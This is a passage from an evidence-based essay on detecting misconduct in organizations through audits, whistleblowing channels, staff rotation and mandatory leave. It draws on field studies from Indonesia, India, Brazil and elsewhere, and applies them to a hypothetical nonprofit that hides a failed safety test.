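An organization might hope that its own members will keep watch and save it from paying an auditor. Olken tested both approaches in the Indonesian road experiment. Guaranteeing audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. The researchers also tried to strengthen the public meetings at which project officials account for the money. Villagers rarely attend without a written invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In a randomly chosen third of the 608 villages, the researchers gave out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In another third, they also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations and had a summary of the replies read out at the meeting.

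The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither version reduced overall missing spending by more than about three points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In villages that received only invitations, missing labor payments fell by 14 to 22 points, while missing materials, a much larger part of the cost, hardly changed. Workers had a personal reason to challenge false wage claims, but nobody gained much individually from pursuing missing materials.

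The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out, by roughly five to nine points. Where neighborhood heads handed them out, the replies were more favorable and missing spending did not fall. Managers who choose which staff answer a survey may get similarly flattering results.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reexamined the experiment in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that the meetings did reduce missing spending in villages with no audit due, but not in villages that expected one. People may check less when they know a professional will do it, so an organization that brings in an auditor should not assume its staff will stay as watchful.

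The audits reduced theft mainly by deterrence. The auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction, to make the threat of an audit credible, and the rest only after the engineers had measured the roads. Losses did not differ significantly between the two groups. Each audit cost about $335, just under 4 percent of the average project's cost, and reduced theft by about $468.

### Fixing the standard

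The standard should describe the result that matters, because an auditor who checks something else can miss the misconduct. In Indonesia, officials reported accurate prices but billed for materials that never arrived, so comparing invoices with market prices would not have revealed the fraud.

The government auditors reported many procedural faults, which were useful leads because villages with better paperwork scores had less money missing. But a missing receipt does not prove theft, and Olken suggests this is one reason almost 20 percent of spending still disappeared in villages that knew they would be audited.

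Suppose the nonprofit with the failed safety test asks an auditor to confirm that it "follows its reporting policy". The auditor may do little more than check that a policy exists and that someone signed the forms. A better standard would require every safety test run during the year to appear, with its result, in the report to the regulator. The auditor can then compare the report with the computer logs.

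### Choosing and paying the auditor

The best evidence on this step comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution to the state regulator. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

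Under the usual system, a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor and make payment depend on the report. Strict auditors would lose clients, so auditors could profit from a reputation for leniency. If the plant and the auditor had already agreed what the report would show, the auditor had no reason to collect samples. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

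To find the true pollution levels, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat the measurements without warning. The table shows the results for airborne particles at plants under the usual system.

| Particle reading | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Just within the legal limit (75–100 percent of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. The rechecks did not cluster in that range, as they would have if the plants had been aiming for it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The rules already let the regulator disqualify dishonest auditors and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still reported false readings.

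In 233 of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the readings, unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

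False reports of compliance fell from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms. Plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visit. Part of that gap came from a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

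Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the changes and the sample was too small to test them separately. There are some hints that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Firms that had recently faced a recheck also became more accurate at plants outside the new system.

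The parts of the Gujarat reform probably depend on one another. A plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody rechecked the auditor's work. Even with rechecks, an auditor chosen by the plant would need to please it to be hired again. If the only change were a higher fee, the auditor could keep the extra money or pass it back to the client. So if an organization's board chooses the auditor but management sets the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, the organization cannot count on getting Gujarat's results.

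This evidence should apply to mission-driven organizations better than most evidence about theft does, because it concerns auditors' incentives, and auditors need not share the organization's cause. An auditor who does share it, or who depends on the same funder, may be lenient regardless of the fee. This is a real problem in AI safety because the field is so small.

A small nonprofit has no regulator to assign it an auditor, but it can imitate the arrangement. Its socially independent directors, or a funder, could choose the firm and agree on a fee that is fixed for several years and that management cannot withhold. They could also pay a second firm to repeat a random sample of the work.

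### Setting access

Even an honest auditor can be misled if the organization decides what the auditor sees. Brazil's federal comptroller avoided this in an audit program that began in 2003, which Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) studied in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* The comptroller picked municipalities by public lottery, usually 60 at a time, and randomly selected which of their federally funded projects to inspect. Ten to fifteen auditors spent a week or two in each municipality. They were hired through a competitive exam and earned high salaries, which made them harder to bribe.

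The auditors read the accounts and checked that the goods and services existed. In one town they visited three schools that were supposed to provide lunches and found that one had received none for a year. But if they suspected a problem in another project, they needed a new order from the central office to look at it.

An organization can write most of this into the audit contract. The auditor should draw the sample from a complete list, see original records instead of summaries, and interview staff without a manager present. The organization may be justified in refusing some requests, for instance to protect personal data or security secrets. The auditor should list every refusal in the report so that readers know what the conclusions do not cover.

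### Deciding who sees the findings and what follows

Brazil's comptroller published its reports online and sent them to prosecutors, police, courts and the local council. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities that the lottery selected between July 2006 and March 2013. Auditors found about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. Both groups faced the same risk of selection, so the 8 percent measures only the added effect of having been audited before. The effect of the program as a whole could be larger.

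Fear of prosecution seems to be the main reason for the reduction. An earlier audit raised the chance of a later police crackdown or conviction by about 20 percent, mostly in places with a judicial district. Second-term mayors, who could not run again, did not respond significantly less than mayors who could. In the researchers' statistical model, legal consequences explain 72 percent of the reduction, but this estimate is rough because it depends on the model's assumptions and the comparisons between groups of mayors are imprecise. Mismanagement, such as badly completed documents, did not lead to legal action, and it did not decline.

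Publicity spread the effect of audits to neighboring municipalities. In municipalities with an AM radio station, corruption was 7.5 percent lower after each audit of a neighboring municipality. In those without local media, audits of neighbors made no detectable difference.

Prosecution will probably deter a believer less, for the reasons given in the first section. Consequences for the project may work better. A funder could hold back the next payment, or the board could suspend the work, until the auditor confirms that the problem is fixed. None of the three studies tested this.

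The response should also cover moderate breaches. In Gujarat, the regulator warned plants of closure or cut off their utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit. Nearly all the improvement appears to have come from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

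The organization should agree on the consequences before the audit begins, when nobody knows whose project they will hurt. The auditor should send the report directly to the independent directors. Managers need a chance to correct factual errors, but if they alone see the first draft, they can negotiate the worst findings out of it.

### What audits do badly

**Conduct that leaves no record.** Auditors rely on records, and a spoken instruction to drop a test result may leave none. Comparing the logs with the report would show that the report left out the result, but not who decided to omit it. A colleague who heard the instruction would be a better source for that.

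**An audit is a weak check if the audited organization wrote the standard.** The CIA lawyer who reviewed the interrogation tapes compared them with legal guidance that was based on the agency's own description of its methods. Similarly, a nonprofit that promises only "appropriate" testing and decides for itself what "appropriate" means is very unlikely to fail an audit. A funder or the independent directors should approve the standard, and management should not be able to change it once the audit has begun.

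**Staged compliance.** Gujarat's plants knew the dates of the audit visits in advance, even under the new system. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could switch on its pollution controls or run its boilers more gently on the day of a visit. The unannounced rechecks made this harder. The equivalent in an office is to request files at short notice, from dates the auditor picks.

**Displacement.** The Indonesian and Chilean studies suggest that misconduct can move to whatever auditors don't check. Avis and colleagues looked for a similar shift in Brazil but found no change in the type of corruption or in how municipalities divided their budgets. Auditors also did not find less corruption when they returned to the same sectors. Random selection may have helped, since mayors could not predict which projects auditors would inspect. But the study counts only corruption that auditors found,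 so it cannot rule out that some mayors learned to hide it better.

Auditing some municipalities can also increase corruption in their neighbors. *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023), a draft study of Puerto Rico, estimates that reported corruption rose by 51 percent in municipalities where two-thirds of the neighbors had a timely audit. The opposite happened in Brazil, and one draft estimate cannot settle which result is more typical. The Puerto Rico estimate is still a reason to include an organization's affiliates and close partners in the audit, so that staff cannot move a questionable project to them.

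### How long the effects last

In Brazil, the effect did not vary detectably with the number of years since the last audit. In Puerto Rico, the effect did not last. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found much less corruption where auditors reported shortly before an election. Mayors there won reelection more often, but later audits found no less corruption in those places than elsewhere. The researchers conclude that voters had picked politicians who were responsive but still corruptible.

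One likely reason for the difference is that Brazil's mayors could not predict the next audit. A funder who orders a single audit just before renewing a grant could make the same mistake as Puerto Rico's voters, so repeated audits at unpredictable times are safer.

Auditors can also lose their independence over time. Olken warns that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors they had dealt with before. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the rechecks might begin to collude with the auditors. Neither experiment ran long enough to show whether this happens.

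### Judging an audit from its published terms

Donors and journalists usually cannot repeat an audit, but they can ask to see the terms the auditor worked under. Four questions cover most of the important points.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected the auditor? | Independent directors, a funder or a regulator, who also set the fee | Management, which can replace the auditor next year |
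| What was the auditor refused? | The report lists each refusal and the reason for it | Management chose the sample, or the report does not discuss access |
| May the auditor publish? | Yes, with narrow exceptions that someone outside management decides | Only with management's approval |
| What happens after a bad finding? | A named person must act by a set date, and the auditor checks again | Management will "consider" the recommendations |

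The question about selection has the most direct support, which comes from Gujarat. The question about refusals rests mainly on case inquiries, such as those into the CIA program. It also helps to ask what the audit cost, because a fee too low to cover the work suggests that the auditor skipped some of it.

An organization that will not disclose the terms of an audit should get little credit for it. Donors also should not read too much into a clean audit of the annual accounts, because the accountant was checking the finances and would normally have no reason to ask whether a report to a regulator left out a failed safety test.

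## Building a reporting channel that people use

An internal reporting channel, such as a hotline, an ombudsperson or a board contact, lets staff report things an auditor would miss, like a spoken instruction to drop a failed test.

Employees expose a large share of the misconduct that comes to light. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, cites research by Dyck and colleagues, who found that employees detect and report corporate misconduct more often than auditors, analysts or the media do. Soltes also cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips exposed nearly 40 percent of cases. Frauds exposed by tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. Employee complaints trigger more than half of US federal workplace safety inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky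 Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025). These figures cover only known cases, so they do not measure how much misconduct employees see but never report.

### Where concerns get lost

Before a concern can change anything, someone must notice the conduct, recognize it as wrong and tell a person with authority. That person must investigate, and the organization must act on the result. If the organization then punishes the employee who spoke up, the next witness will probably keep quiet.

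In a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. Only 1,764 of them, a little under half, told someone with the authority to act. Another 601 told only friends, family, coworkers or an unspecified person (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019, *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*).

Concerns also drop out after they are reported. CFO, a trade publication, describes a study of nearly 200,000 hotline reports at 500 organizations. Sixty-five percent of the reports were serious enough to investigate, and 46 percent led to some action. If about half of witnesses report and 46 percent of reports lead to action, fewer than one witness in four makes a report that leads to action. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different organizations and some reports are mistaken. A hotline provider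 also helped produce the study of hotline reports.

The federal survey counts only people who already thought that what they saw was wrong, so it misses the reports lost earlier, when someone sees misconduct but doesn't recognize it. Mission-driven organizations may lose many reports this way. A researcher who hears that a failed test will be left out of a report may take the omission for an expert judgment about relevance, especially if the news comes from an admired colleague.

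A shared cause also makes reporting feel like betrayal. Dungan and colleagues found that employees who cared more about loyalty to their organization were less likely to report, while those who cared more about fair treatment of people outside it were more likely to. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) used the same survey to compare employees who saw the least cooperation and teamwork in their unit with those who saw the most. The chance of reporting a member of one's own unit was 61 percent in the least cohesive units and 48 percent in the most cohesive. The chance of reporting someone outside the unit was 42 percent in the least cohesive units and 59 percent in the most cohesive, perhaps because close colleagues protect a reporter from retaliation.

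Bergemann and Aven found the same pattern in an experiment with 294 employed people, who were randomly assigned to read about either a close or a divided team. The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause, though the experiment measured only what people said they would do. A 20-person nonprofit may be a single close-knit group. Its members would then stay silent about one another, and the organization would have no outsiders for them to report.

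Witnesses who believe in the cause may reason as the rule-breaker does and decide that a scandal would lead to more deaths than the breach. People who have not yet absorbed a group's outlook may find it easier to speak up. In the CIA program, newly arrived officers reported the threats made with a handgun and a power drill.

One response is to appeal to a wider loyalty. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between loyalties to different groups, and that drawing attention to the more inclusive group may make reporting easier. An organization's policy could do this by naming the people its work is meant to protect and stating that staff owe them accurate information. Explaining the channel also helps, though perhaps more narrowly. In the study by Dungan and colleagues, organizational factors such as teaching staff how to disclose wrongdoing had a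 weaker link with whether people reported, but they were the only significant predictors of whether people reported inside the organization or outside it.

### What studies of hotlines found

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed US companies through one hotline provider. The data included the type of problem, how much information the reporter gave, how often managers opened the report, how long the review took and how it ended, but not the report's free text. About 55 percent of reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 16 percent concerned business integrity, including bribery and false records, and under 1 percent concerned accounting.

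Companies that received more reports later had fewer major lawsuits and paid less in government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers' summary of an earlier draft, gives the size of the link with lawsuits. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's use of its channel.

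| | After one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Companies with busy hotlines faced fewer lawsuits. They should have faced more if the number of reports mainly reflected the amount of misconduct, so this is evidence against treating a quiet hotline as good news. It does not prove that the hotlines prevented anything, because good managers could have caused both the heavy use and the small number of lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines heavily were also more profitable and better governed, and companies whose accounts showed signs of manipulation used theirs less. Lawsuit counts would also leave out much mission-justified misconduct, which often has no obvious victim.

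Soltes tested whether hotlines work at all by sending nearly 250 companies four invented inquiries each, about manipulated accounts, a bribe, harassment and discrimination. One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. About 10 percent did not respond promptly. These were large and mid-sized listed companies, which are more likely than small ones to have a compliance department.

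The other 90 percent or so responded, which is some evidence that companies don't set up hotlines only for show. But the inquiries were requests for advice about something that might happen, so a prompt answer does not show that the company would have investigated a real case. An earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, where the hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year and nobody investigated them adequately until 2014. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft, which cost the company more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

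### What retaliation predicts

Estimates of how often employers retaliate depend heavily on whom researchers ask. The website Likelier quotes a 2018 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative in which 44 percent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. A survey of 1,000 California workers for NELP (2022), a workers' rights advocacy group, also found frequent retaliation and little reporting. Both surveys rely on the judgment of employees, who may blame retaliation for a bad review that had another cause, or never learn that it was why they missed a promotion.

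Retaliation rates are higher among people who sued. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, studied up to 1,168 whistleblowers who had filed lawsuits accusing companies of defrauding the US government. Employers fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases and opened an internal investigation in 6 percent. Only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, and an employee whose company fixed the problem would have had little reason to sue. Dey and colleagues also used public records to estimate that whistleblowers' incomes were 7 to 9 percent below those of similar colleagues up to ten years later, with rank-and-file employees bearing most of the cost.

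Natural experiments give better evidence of how fear affects reporting. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Employees then filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so the extra complaints were not all frivolous. The effects were concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

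Legal protection can change conduct too. From the 1970s, courts in one US state after another barred employers from firing people for reporting violations or for claiming compensation after an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injury and illness rates fell by 11 to 13 percent where courts did this, but could not separate the effect of protecting whistleblowers from that of protecting injured workers. Laws that state legislatures passed for the same purpose had less consistent effects, and worked better where employers faced larger penalties. A promise not to retaliate therefore probably does little unless the organization faces a penalty for breaking it.

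Rewards also seem to deter fraud. In 2011, the US markets regulator began a program under the Dodd-Frank Act that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Berger and Lee compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed because their shareholders included pension funds of states with similar laws. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. The estimate is based on warning signs in company accounts, so the drop could partly reflect managers learning to hide fraud better. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied court decisions that raised rewards for exposing fraud against the government. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which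 suggests that case quality did not fall.

None of this evidence concerns people breaking rules for a cause. The findings about dismissal should still apply fairly well, because a witness who shares the cause also needs an income. The findings about rewards are less certain to apply, since such a witness may not want money for exposing the organization.

No study covered here directly tests whether retaliation signals undiscovered misconduct. The best indirect evidence is that when being fired cost employees less, more violations came to light at the companies where retaliation was more likely, so fear had probably been hiding them. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, which surveyed military and civilian staff at a large US base, gives the idea mixed support. Women experienced more retaliation when the wrongdoing was serious, but among men the significant predictors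 were a lack of support from others and a lack of power.

Retaliation is also a warning sign because it makes misconduct less likely to be detected. It does not prove that the reporter was right, since a manager may punish an unfounded accusation out of anger. When retaliation is confirmed, the board should have an outsider examine both the original concern and the manager's other projects.

### Design choices

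Research offers limited guidance on how to design a channel. *Whistleblowing systems* (Scherbarth and Behringer, 2021) reviewed 45 studies and found too little data for clear specifications. Of the 28 empirical papers, 19 were experiments. Much of the advice below therefore rests on reasoning and individual cases.

**Anonymity with two-way contact.** Anonymity makes people more willing to report, but anonymous reports are harder to investigate and may attract frivolous complaints. Thirteen percent of the companies that Soltes studied discouraged anonymous reporting, and those with recent violations or signs of weak financial controls were more likely to do so. Most companies asked for more details before answering an inquiry, so an inquiry left in a one-way suggestion box would often have gone unanswered. A web system can let the recipient ask questions without learning the reporter's name.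 In a small organization, the content may still identify the reporter, such as when only four people attended the meeting described. The recipient should discuss that risk with the reporter before contacting anyone else.

A recipient outside the organization has less to lose by taking a report seriously, but may not understand the work. More than 90 percent of the companies in Soltes's draft used an outside hotline provider, although the draft also cites research that favored keeping reports in-house. A mission-driven organization needs a recipient who is socially independent of its managers. Staff should also be able to speak to someone in person. *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a guide from the anti-corruption research center U4, describes organizations where staff first preferred a web form and moved to face-to-face conversations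 as trust grew. It also recommends opening the channel to former staff, volunteers and contractors.

PARI Center's *About That Confidential Employee Hotline* describes how investigations can go wrong. A powerful chief executive may order the compliance officer to end the inquiry, or a member of the board's audit committee may pass the matter to the company's lawyer without realizing that the lawyer has a conflict of interest. To prevent this, the system can send every report about senior managers, illegal conduct or false statements to two socially independent directors as soon as anyone else receives it. More than half of reports concern personnel matters, so sending the directors everything would bury the serious cases.

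**Deadlines.** Soltes waited two weeks for each reply, because an employee who has to decide whether to go along with a bribe cannot wait much longer. One company answered the bribery inquiry three weeks later and blamed a problem with its mailbox. A reasonable rule might require a reply within a week and a decision on whether to investigate within a month. If the organization misses either deadline, the independent directors should hear about it automatically. A deadline for finishing the investigation is riskier, because it could push investigators to close difficult cases early.

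Companies often don't tell people who report misconduct what happened, because they worry about lawsuits and the privacy of the accused. But someone who hears nothing can't tell whether the company acted. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees hold back from reporting to regulators partly because they doubt that anyone will investigate. Whoever receives the report can usually say whether the investigation upheld the concern and whether anything changed, without revealing how the organization punished anyone.

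**Protection for outside reporting.** According to figures that Soltes cites, 83 percent of the people who reported to the US markets regulator's whistleblower program had raised the matter internally first. This may reassure managers who fear that staff will take every disagreement to a regulator or a journalist. An outside route also gives managers a reason to deal with a concern before it leaves the organization. The policy should name the regulators that staff may contact without permission, and no employment or severance contract should restrict that contact. An organization can still protect security secrets and personal data by specifying which authorities may receive them.

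**Rewards.** Scherbarth and Behringer describe three experiments in which financial incentives made people more willing to report internally and one that found the opposite. Rewards could also make colleagues suspicious of one another, and U4 reports that Kenya's reward program was largely ineffective because whistleblowers had weak protection. Insurance against lost income seems a better fit for a mission-driven organization. In a small sample of career histories studied by Dey and colleagues, whistleblowers took about a year on average to find a new job. An organization could therefore promise a year's salary to anyone it dismisses soon after an honest report, with an outsider deciding disputed cases. An underperforming employee might file a weak complaint to get the money, so the outsider would need to check whether the performance concerns began before the report.

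### Reading a year's figures

In an invented organization with 200 staff, the reporting channel received eight reports in year 1 and three in year 2. The chief executive told the board that the culture had improved. The last two columns show two sets of year 2 figures that would fit that drop.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, healthy | Year 2, fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Anonymous reports | 3 (38%) | 1 (33%) | 3 (100%) |
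| Reports that the investigation upheld | 4 (50%) | 1 (33%) | 3 (100%) |
| Median time to close | 30 days | 25 days | 110 days |
| Year 1's named reporters still employed a year later | – | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The drop is weak evidence that the underlying rate of reporting changed. If the rate had stayed the same, three or fewer of the 11 reports would still fall in the second year about 11 percent of the time.

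The departures are more informative. If 15 percent of all staff leave in a normal year, three or more of the five named reporters would leave by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The three may still have left for reasons other than retaliation, and unhappy employees may be more likely both to report and to leave. An independent director should call all three and ask why they left. The director should also check the pay, promotions and assignments of the two who stayed, since they could have faced retaliation too.

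The rise in anonymous reports fits the same explanation. If each reporter still had a 38 percent chance of choosing anonymity, all three would do so about 5 percent of the time. A high share of anonymous reports can be harmless in a new channel that people do not yet trust, but a sharp rise after named reporters have left suggests that what happened to them made other staff wary of giving their names.

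The share of reports upheld is the hardest figure to interpret. A very high share can mean people speak up only when they have proof, so early suspicions that could prevent harm go unreported. A very low share can mean complaints are weak or investigators are protecting someone. In the study described in CFO, 46 percent of reports led to action, but this is only a loose comparison because the study covered different organizations and counted actions rather than upheld reports. If there are only three cases a year, a director can read the files instead of relying on the share.

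Reports may take a long time to close because of one complicated case or because managers are stalling. Here the median time to close rose from 30 to 110 days while the number of reports fell, so a heavier caseload cannot explain the delay. The director should check which step held up each case.

An anonymous survey run by someone outside the organization can show how many concerns never reach the channel. Suppose 20 of the 200 staff say they saw a serious breach in year 2, and only three of them reported it. That reporting rate of 15 percent is far below the roughly one-half in the federal survey. But several people may have seen the same breach, so the survey should ask those who didn't report it why they stayed silent. A low rate is less worrying if they say a colleague had already reported the breach than if they say they feared for their jobs or the mission.

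If a channel has received no reports, the board needs to test it before taking comfort from that. When critics accused the media company 21st Century Fox of ignoring misconduct by a television host, it replied that no employee had ever used its hotline to report misconduct there. According to Soltes's draft, people familiar with the company said that nobody had discussed having a hotline. The company said the hotline had existed for more than a decade, but that it had only recently begun to highlight it to employees. A director can send a test message through the channel and ask ten randomly chosen employees how they would report the chief executive.

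## Rotating staff, enforcing leave and limiting terms

Rotation and compulsory leave routinely put someone else in a person's job, so unlike a reporting channel, they don't depend on a witness deciding to come forward. Moving people can break up a relationship that misconduct depends on, such as one between an official and a regular briber. A successor or stand-in can also see files that the usual jobholder has kept private. And someone who expects a successor may behave better, or admit a problem, before that person arrives.

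### Breaking up corrupt relationships

In 1998 the German government told its agencies to rotate staff regularly in posts at risk of corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea with a laboratory game whose instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could send up to nine talers, the game's currency, to a player acting as an official. The experimenters tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and took three talers from each of 16 other participants. Offering a bribe cost the firm a further two talers, and accepting one carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything.

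Suppose the firm sends the official a bribe of six talers. If the official returns the favor, both finish the round with 48. If the official keeps the bribe but chooses the honest option, the official gets 54 and the firm 28. An official who will never knowingly meet the firm again therefore earns more by cheating it. An official paired with the same firm every round would risk losing later bribes by doing so.

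Abbink paired the players at random in every round and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which the pairs stayed together.

| | Same pair throughout | New pairing each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official chose the corrupt option | 43.3% | 14.3% |

The effect is large, but no real agency can give a firm a new, anonymous official for every transaction. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to rotation.

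Later experiments broadly support the result for officials, but less clearly for bribers. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favors less often under rotation, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), the officials had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

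This mechanism should do little against most mission-justified misconduct, because a researcher who hides a failed safety test to save a project isn't expecting a favor in return. Rotation is more relevant to people who check an organization from outside. A funder's program officer who has defended the same grantee for years may have become too close to it, and a colleague could take over the grant. According to U4, some customs administrations move officials between offices at regular intervals for a similar reason.

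### Expecting a successor

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a bank in Argentina that routinely reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. Officers tended not to report bad news when it reflected poorly on their own ability. When they expected to be reassigned, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news about repayment. Reporting a problem themselves did less damage to their careers than having a successor expose it.

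This is more promising for mission-driven organizations, because the successor doesn't have to doubt the cause. Someone who inherits a hidden failure has a selfish reason to report it quickly, before others blame them for it. But a bad loan eventually becomes obvious when the borrower stops paying. If a failed safety test might never come to light, the successor can keep quiet at little risk.

The successor also has to be able to prove who caused the problem. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) distinguishes hard information, which a manager can verify, from soft information, such as an officer's impression of a borrower. When a loan based on soft information goes wrong, the bank can't tell whether to blame the officer who made it or the one who took it over, so both have less reason to work hard. The study used data on individual loans and found that rotation can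 hurt performance.

A written handover could reduce that problem. The person leaving would list every known fault, open complaint and unreported result, and send a copy to someone outside the team. The successor would have, say, 60 days to add anything missing, and would then share responsibility for any problems the records show. None of these studies tested such a handover, but the idea follows from what made the Argentine officers more candid.

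### Misconduct can travel with the person

Moving a rule-breaker may also spread the misconduct. The strongest evidence comes from London, where Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart followed about 35,000 police officers and staff from 2011 to 2014. People who behave alike may choose to work together, so the researchers used officers' moves between work groups to separate peer influence from that choice. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* reports that a 10 percent increase in the share of an officer's peers with a history of misconduct raised the officer's own chance of misconduct over the next three months by nearly 8 percent. Misconduct also fell among the remaining officers when the number of such peers dropped. The study counted allegations, some of which may have been false.

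*Is Police Misconduct Contagious?* (Simpson and Kirk, 2022) found no such effect in Dallas. It used records of 1.17 million incidents that prompted emergency calls in 2013 and 2014 to identify which of 3,475 officers had worked together. Officers who had answered calls with previously disciplined colleagues were no more likely to commit misconduct later, and an officer's own record was a better predictor.

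The two results are compatible, because the Dallas study measured chance encounters at the scene of a call and the London study measured membership of the same work group. People probably learn more about what they can get away with from a team they see every day. The Dallas study also counted only misconduct that led to discipline, mostly breaches of internal rules such as the sick-leave policy, so it is a poor guide to whether officers learn from one another to plant evidence.

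Two studies from Chicago suggest that colleagues influence misconduct. *Network Exposure and Excessive Use of Force* examined 8,642 officers named in more than one complaint. Those accused alongside colleagues with a history of excessive force were more likely to face excessive-force complaints themselves, though they may have chosen those colleagues. *Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct* (Frake and Harmon, 2023) has a better design because a lottery assigned recruits to training cohorts. It covered 11,121 officers from 266 cohorts. Recruits whose classmates drew more complaints during training drew more complaints throughout their own careers. After promotion, they also increased misconduct among the officers they supervised.

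Rotation did not stop supervising sergeants in Chicago from passing on what they had learned decades earlier, even though about 90 percent of their pairings with officers were new each year. The study cannot show whether longer pairings would have been worse.

An organization should therefore investigate misconduct before it transfers anyone, and should not treat the transfer as the remedy. The same caution applies to tour limits such as the one in the Los Angeles consent decree, because an officer who leaves a gang unit takes the unit's habits to the next posting.

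### The two-week rule

Banks use enforced leave to have a second person look at the work without permanently moving anyone. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) followed large trading losses caused by illegal activity. It tells banks to keep employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The stated reason is that most frauds "require the continual presence of the wrongdoer". The Federal Reserve revised the guidance in October 2025 but kept the rule.

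The conditions attached to the absence matter as much as its length. According to the Federal Reserve, another employee must process the absent person's daily work rather than let it pile up. The bank must cut off the absent employee's remote access, and colleagues must not carry out that employee's instructions. The absence must last until all pending transactions clear. If managers grant an exception, they should record it and tell the internal auditors. Small banks may rotate assignments continuously instead.

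The guidance gives reasons but no measurements. Those usually come from ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey in which fraud examiners described 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. The employer had job rotation or mandatory vacation in 27 percent of cases.

| | With rotation or mandatory vacation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $65,000 | $128,000 |
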